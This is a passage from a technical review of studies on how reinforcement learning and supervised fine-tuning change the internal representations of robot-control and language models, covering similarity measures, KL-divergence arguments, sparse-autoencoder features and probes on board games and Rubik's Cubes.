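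Organisation by action may still depend on language. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, studied the tokens from which π0 produces its actions. They trained small networks to match π0's representations of these tokens to a separate model's representations of the instructions, then tested the networks on tasks left out of their training. The networks matched them correctly 62.7% of the time before π0 learned the new tasks. This accuracy fell sharply early in π0's training on those tasks, partly recovered and then declined again.

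Success on familiar tasks rose almost throughout training, while success on altered tasks rose and fell with the match. Ranking the six checkpoints by the match or by success on altered tasks gave nearly the same order, with one neighbouring pair swapped (a rank correlation of 0.943). However, the checkpoints all come from one training run, so something else that changed during training could have affected both.

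Xu and colleagues then added a loss that pulls the action representations towards those of the matching instructions. An instruction does not specify the exact position of a cup or the timing of a grasp, so the method splits each action representation into a shared part and a private part. Only the shared part has to match the instruction, and the two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation. On a real two-armed robot, average success rose from 51.3% to 70.0% on familiar tasks and from 49.5% to 71.0% on generalisation tests. The best teacher model was trained on videos of hands handling objects, and a text-only teacher did worst of those tested.

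### Control, narrow data or copying

Learning to control a robot does not seem to require a model to lose its original knowledge. Dalal and colleagues' anchored model learned the same tasks from the same demonstrations, kept far more of that knowledge and controlled the robot better. Standard training probably overwrites knowledge because nothing in the training objective protects it. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) recovers some of it afterwards by merging the robot model's parameters with those of a vision-language model.

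Narrow training data best explains which knowledge the models lose. OpenVLA kept its knowledge of colour because its varied demonstrations made colour useful, whereas the model trained only on the green mug ignored colour. But every model in these comparisons learned by copying demonstrations, so the loss might also come from never having to deal with the results of their own actions. Training models by reward on equally narrow tasks could help separate the two explanations.

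In a small test, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on pick-and-place tasks, once by copying demonstrations and once by reward. Reward training left its Act2Answer scores almost unchanged, at 88% for colour and 61% for shape, while copying lowered them to 82% and 53%. Neither method restored the knowledge that OpenVLA had already lost.

Some of the damage from copying may be to the model's control of the arm. After copying, OpenVLA scored 37% on questions about time and 38% on symmetry. Placing the cube on one of the two pictures at random would score about 50%, so the lower scores suggest that the arm often missed both pictures.

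*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared reward training with copying expert play, starting from the same weights, in three puzzle games and a simulated house. The trained models then answered questions about images from these environments, such as how many holes were in the ice. Reward training raised accuracy by up to about 11 percentage points, while copying expert play did not improve it.

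Probes of the image encoder showed no consistent change during reward training. In one game, probe accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% in the image encoder but rose from 81% to 92% in a middle layer of the language model. The network's attention to the image also increased slightly. When the researchers artificially increased this attention in the original model, its accuracy on questions about the same game rose from 28.9% to 33.9%, so better use of existing visual information explains part of the gain.

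This is the best evidence here that copying is part of the cause, but the two methods also used different data. The reward-trained model learned from 19,200 of its own attempts (150 rounds of 16 games, with eight attempts at each), including its mistakes. The copying model learned from 2,400 expert runs, each used four times. Training a model to copy the reward-trained model's attempts would be a fairer comparison, although it would also learn to copy the mistakes.

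The model also gave its actions as text, so it never had to switch from words to arm movements. The questions concerned features that mattered in the games, and reward should help to preserve knowledge of those, so they did not test whether the model still knew about laundry symbols. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that vision-language models trained by reward on one task after another still lose earlier abilities.

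## Language models after reinforcement learning

The game-playing models that Zhang, Liao and colleagues trained started as predictive models and then learned from reward. Developers now routinely train language models this way, rewarding them for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. As with the robot controllers, researchers can compare the same network before and after reinforcement learning to measure how it changes the representations learned from prediction.

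On most measures, reinforcement learning changes a language model only a little, and much less than training it to copy answers from people or other models. The main reason seems to be that the model learns from its own answers. However, small changes can have large effects, and the usual similarity scores can miss them.

### Rewarding a model for its own answers

Supervised fine-tuning is the language model's version of behavioural cloning, with answers from an outside source in place of recorded actions. If *x* is a question, *y* an answer and $\pi_\beta$ the source of the answers, the loss is

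$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\beta}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

In reinforcement learning, the model π writes the answers itself. Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The right answer earns 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. The right answer then has an advantage *A* of +0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) The loss is

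$$\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The group average replaces PPO's critic. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Similarity to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, to compare versions with the same accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely lowered scores on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge and programming, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The robot model OpenVLA showed the same pattern when it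 learned to pick up a can.

To compare representations, the researchers gave the models random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. They used a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of paragraphs that are close neighbours in both models. For models with comparable accuracy on the new task, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reward training and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

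The two methods also used different answers. For supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. The fine-tuned model therefore had to learn another model's way of writing as well as the task, which could explain much of the drop to 0.56.

### Why a model's own answers change it less

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a model can usually solve a task in many ways. They argue that training on its own answers leads it to a solution close to where it started. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* gives the starting model's probability for each answer and *q* the trained model's, the divergence in bits is

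$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a model can solve a problem by method A or method B, but gets it wrong half the time. One way to improve it is to train it only on its own correct answers. Another is to train it on answers from a model that always uses method B.

| | Starting model | Its own correct answers | Another model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, by method A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
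| Right, by method B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence from start, in bits | 0 | 1.00 | 3.32 |

Both solutions always give right answers, but the second is much farther from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no distribution that gives only right answers is closer to the starting model than the one in the middle column. They also prove that reward training converges to the closest solution the network can represent, under conditions that real networks only approximate. In this example, training in small steps would probably push method A above 0.8, because the model would sample and reinforce it more often. Even a model that always used method A would be only 1.32 bits from the starting model.

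The two losses also differ in that only GRPO learns from wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, the researchers tried two more methods on the chemistry questions. Training the model to copy only its own correct answers gave results similar to GRPO's. Training it on both correct and wrong answers from other models gave results similar to those of supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore matters more than the use of wrong ones.

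In a stricter test, a small image network first learned to classify handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so "2" was an acceptable answer for a picture of an 8. Supervised training with arbitrary labels, such as "0" for every even digit, damaged the network's recognition of clothing more than reward training did. But when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, supervised training caused less forgetting than reward training, so the protection of old knowledge does not come from reward itself.

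The divergence from the starting network on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 across these small networks and 0.71 for the language models. Both figures use the divergence with *p* and *q* swapped, but the direction used in the proof did nearly as well in the small networks (0.93). The size of the change in a network's internal activity predicted forgetting less well, with an R² of 0.52 to 0.55, so a drop in similarity from 0.94 to 0.56 is only a rough guide to how much a model has forgotten.

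Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found a similar difference in behaviour unrelated to the training task. They trained four models on mathematics or programming, then tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, answered truthfully and avoided agreeing with users' mistakes, among other things. Scores shifted by 1.53 percentage points on average after reward training and 4.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved scores about as often as it worsened them.

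The researchers also measured the distance between the models' representations of examples with and without a given trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Supervised fine-tuning shrank this distance for several of the seven traits, including refusal and power-seeking, while reward training largely preserved it. Across the trained models, changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with strengths from 0.57 to 0.95.

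Elcock and colleagues say their reward training used a KL penalty to keep the model close to the starting model, which could explain part of reward training's advantage. When they added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning in two of the models, the average shift fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points at the strongest setting. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues found less forgetting after reward training than after supervised fine-tuning, even without a penalty.

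### Large gains from small changes

The highest similarity scores come from Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. They trained language models to predict another 27 billion tokens, much of it mathematics, code and science, and then applied reinforcement learning. CKA between the models before and after reinforcement learning was above 0.998 for three models and three kinds of input. In Granite-3.3, one of the three, reinforcement learning changed the weights by about 0.03% of their overall size, compared with 17.5% for the additional prediction training.

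Yet the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. The reward stage raised Granite's score on a test of expert-level science questions from 29% to 53%. When Runwal and colleagues skipped the additional prediction stage, reward training changed the weights by almost the same amount, but scores on competition mathematics stayed near zero.

Du, Tang and colleagues examined what such small changes consist of in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation into a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed direction in the representation, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a paragraph break. Separately trained autoencoders produce different dictionaries, so the researchers trained one autoencoder per layer on data from the starting model and all later stages.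 This let them follow the same feature throughout training.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 600 steps. Its features changed gradually, and they changed most near the output. The biggest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27 of 28. The features that grew stronger responded mostly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases.

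To see whether these changes caused the improvement, the researchers added the strengthened features to the starting model's representations, without training it.

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reward training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

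Du and colleagues estimate that adding the features recovers about 80% of the gain from reward training. At the best strength in this test, adding them did slightly better than reward training. But most of the gain came from putting answers in the required format. A right answer earned the reward only if it appeared inside a particular marker, and the starting model often solved the problem but left the marker out. The share of right answers in any format rose by only 3.3 percentage points after reward training, which is within the margin of error.

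The experiment also shows that CKA can miss changes that affect behaviour. Adding the features shifts every representation in the layer by the same amount. CKA subtracts the average representation before comparing two networks, so it would give this layer a score of exactly 1 against the original. Nearest-neighbour overlap based on distances would not change either. Yet the model's success rate in the required format nearly quadrupled. A CKA above 0.998 shows that a model still arranges its inputs in the same way, but it does not rule out a small change that determines what the model writes.

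Longer training did improve the model's mathematics. After another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also found a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of format features made almost no difference.

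Unlike the format, the arithmetic was hard to transfer. Setting the arithmetic features to a fixed strength in the starting model raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reward training. These features stayed active while the trained model wrote its answer but faded in the starting model. Reward training had apparently changed how the model sustains a calculation, which holding the features at a fixed strength cannot reproduce. The autoencoder may also miss other changes, because its features explain only about half of the variation in the model's activity.

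Researchers disagree about whether reward training teaches models to solve new problems. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model solved only after reward training and gave the starting model 64 attempts at each. It solved all of them at least once, so reward training had made existing solutions more likely. Runwal and colleagues argue that reward training can do more, because their model learned to solve programming problems it had failed in all 16 attempts before the reward stage. But 16 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. By Du and colleagues' figures, a model limited to 16 attempts would on average have missed about 9% of the problems it solved within 64.

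### Does reward improve the representation of a board?

Board games offer a more direct test, because researchers can check what a model represents about the position. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three small language models to find the best move in noughts and crosses from a description of the board. After training, the models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting. The untrained models did so in at most 8%, even when the researchers forced them to use the required format, so format explains little of this gain.

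Nagar and Tan trained probes on a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal scored 1 both before and after reinforcement learning. For harder properties, such as whether a player has to block the opponent, scores started between about 0.69 and 0.86 and changed by no more than 0.005. By this measure, the reward neither added nor removed information.

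A two-dimensional plot of the same layer changed much more. Before training, its main axis separated positions most clearly by whose turn it was, and afterwards by the stage of the game. The statistic for separation by turn fell from 5,285 to 316, while the one for separation by stage rose from 274 to 2,330. Nagar and Tan conclude that reward changes which features dominate the representation. This change is larger than one would expect from the similarity scores in the other studies, and it occurs in the middle of the network. However, the axes of such a plot have no fixed meaning, so the probe results are stronger evidence.

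The reorganisation may also have little to do with how the model chooses its move. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of positions with different best moves and copied the representation from the first position into the model as it was about to answer for the second. Doing this in layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the first position's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the change. The same replacement in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. They infer that the model settles on its move in the late layers. But they replaced the representation at only one point in the text, so information in the middle layers could still have reached the late layers from elsewhere in the prompt.

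Nagar and Tan argue that reinforcement learning improved the models' use of information already in the prompt, but not their grasp of strategy. The models' behaviour supports this, since they chose corresponding moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time, and the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in sentences. As with the language model prompted with a maze, the form of the prompt mattered even though the problem was the same.

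But the probes read the model's representation at the end of the prompt, before the model writes out its reasoning and chooses a move. A better analysis of the position could develop during that reasoning, and Nagar and Tan acknowledge that they would not have detected it. Reward can also make a state easier to read from a network, as in one of the puzzle games that Zhang, Liao and colleagues studied.

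In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) asked the reverse question, whether a better representation of state makes reward training more effective. They trained small transformers from scratch to solve a Rubik's Cube from a list of the colours on its squares. Some transformers learned only to predict the next move of an optimal solution. Others also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either before learning to predict solution moves or at the same time.

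Learning to predict the colours made the cube's state easier to read with linear probes. The networks also relied more on their representation of that state. When the researchers used the probes to replace the represented cube with a different one, these networks more often chose a good move for the new cube.

The researchers then trained each kind of network on the second half of the data, either with more supervised training or with rewards for solving puzzles. The table shows the percentage of standard 3×3×3 cubes each network solved.

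| Supervised training | First half only | Both halves supervised | Second half by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Colours first, then next move | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Colours and next move together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

Reward training added about 4 percentage points for the networks that had learned to predict colours and about 2 for the one that had not. In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues varied only the amount of colour prediction. On the 2×2×2 cube, networks with more accurate state probes gained more from reward training, with a correlation of 0.80 across 41 networks. On the 3×3×3 cube, the correlation was only 0.35, but it was 0.84 without the networks that had the least accurate probes.

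Networks with better representations of the cube solved more cubes before the reward stage, so they had more successes to learn from. This is a simpler explanation for their larger gains than the representation itself helping them learn from reward, though the representation might also help. GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail. In the 2×2×2 experiment, networks without colour prediction solved about 0.01% of cubes before the reward stage, and the best network solved 12.9%. If every cube were equally hard, about one group in 1,250 would include a success for the networks without colour prediction, compared with about two thirds of groups for the best network. Reward training raised the best network's success rate to 37.7%, while the network without colour prediction stayed near zero.

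Comparing networks that solve the same number of cubes but represent them with different accuracy would help separate the two explanations. The study also reports no probe results from after the reward stage. It therefore shows that a better representation can come before a larger gain from reward, but not whether reward improves the representation.

The cube results also show why it is hard to find out what reward alone would produce in a language model. Every language model in these studies had learned to predict text before it received any reward, so its similarity to a predictive model comes largely from that earlier training. A control model trained by reward from random starting weights would almost never write a correct answer, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.
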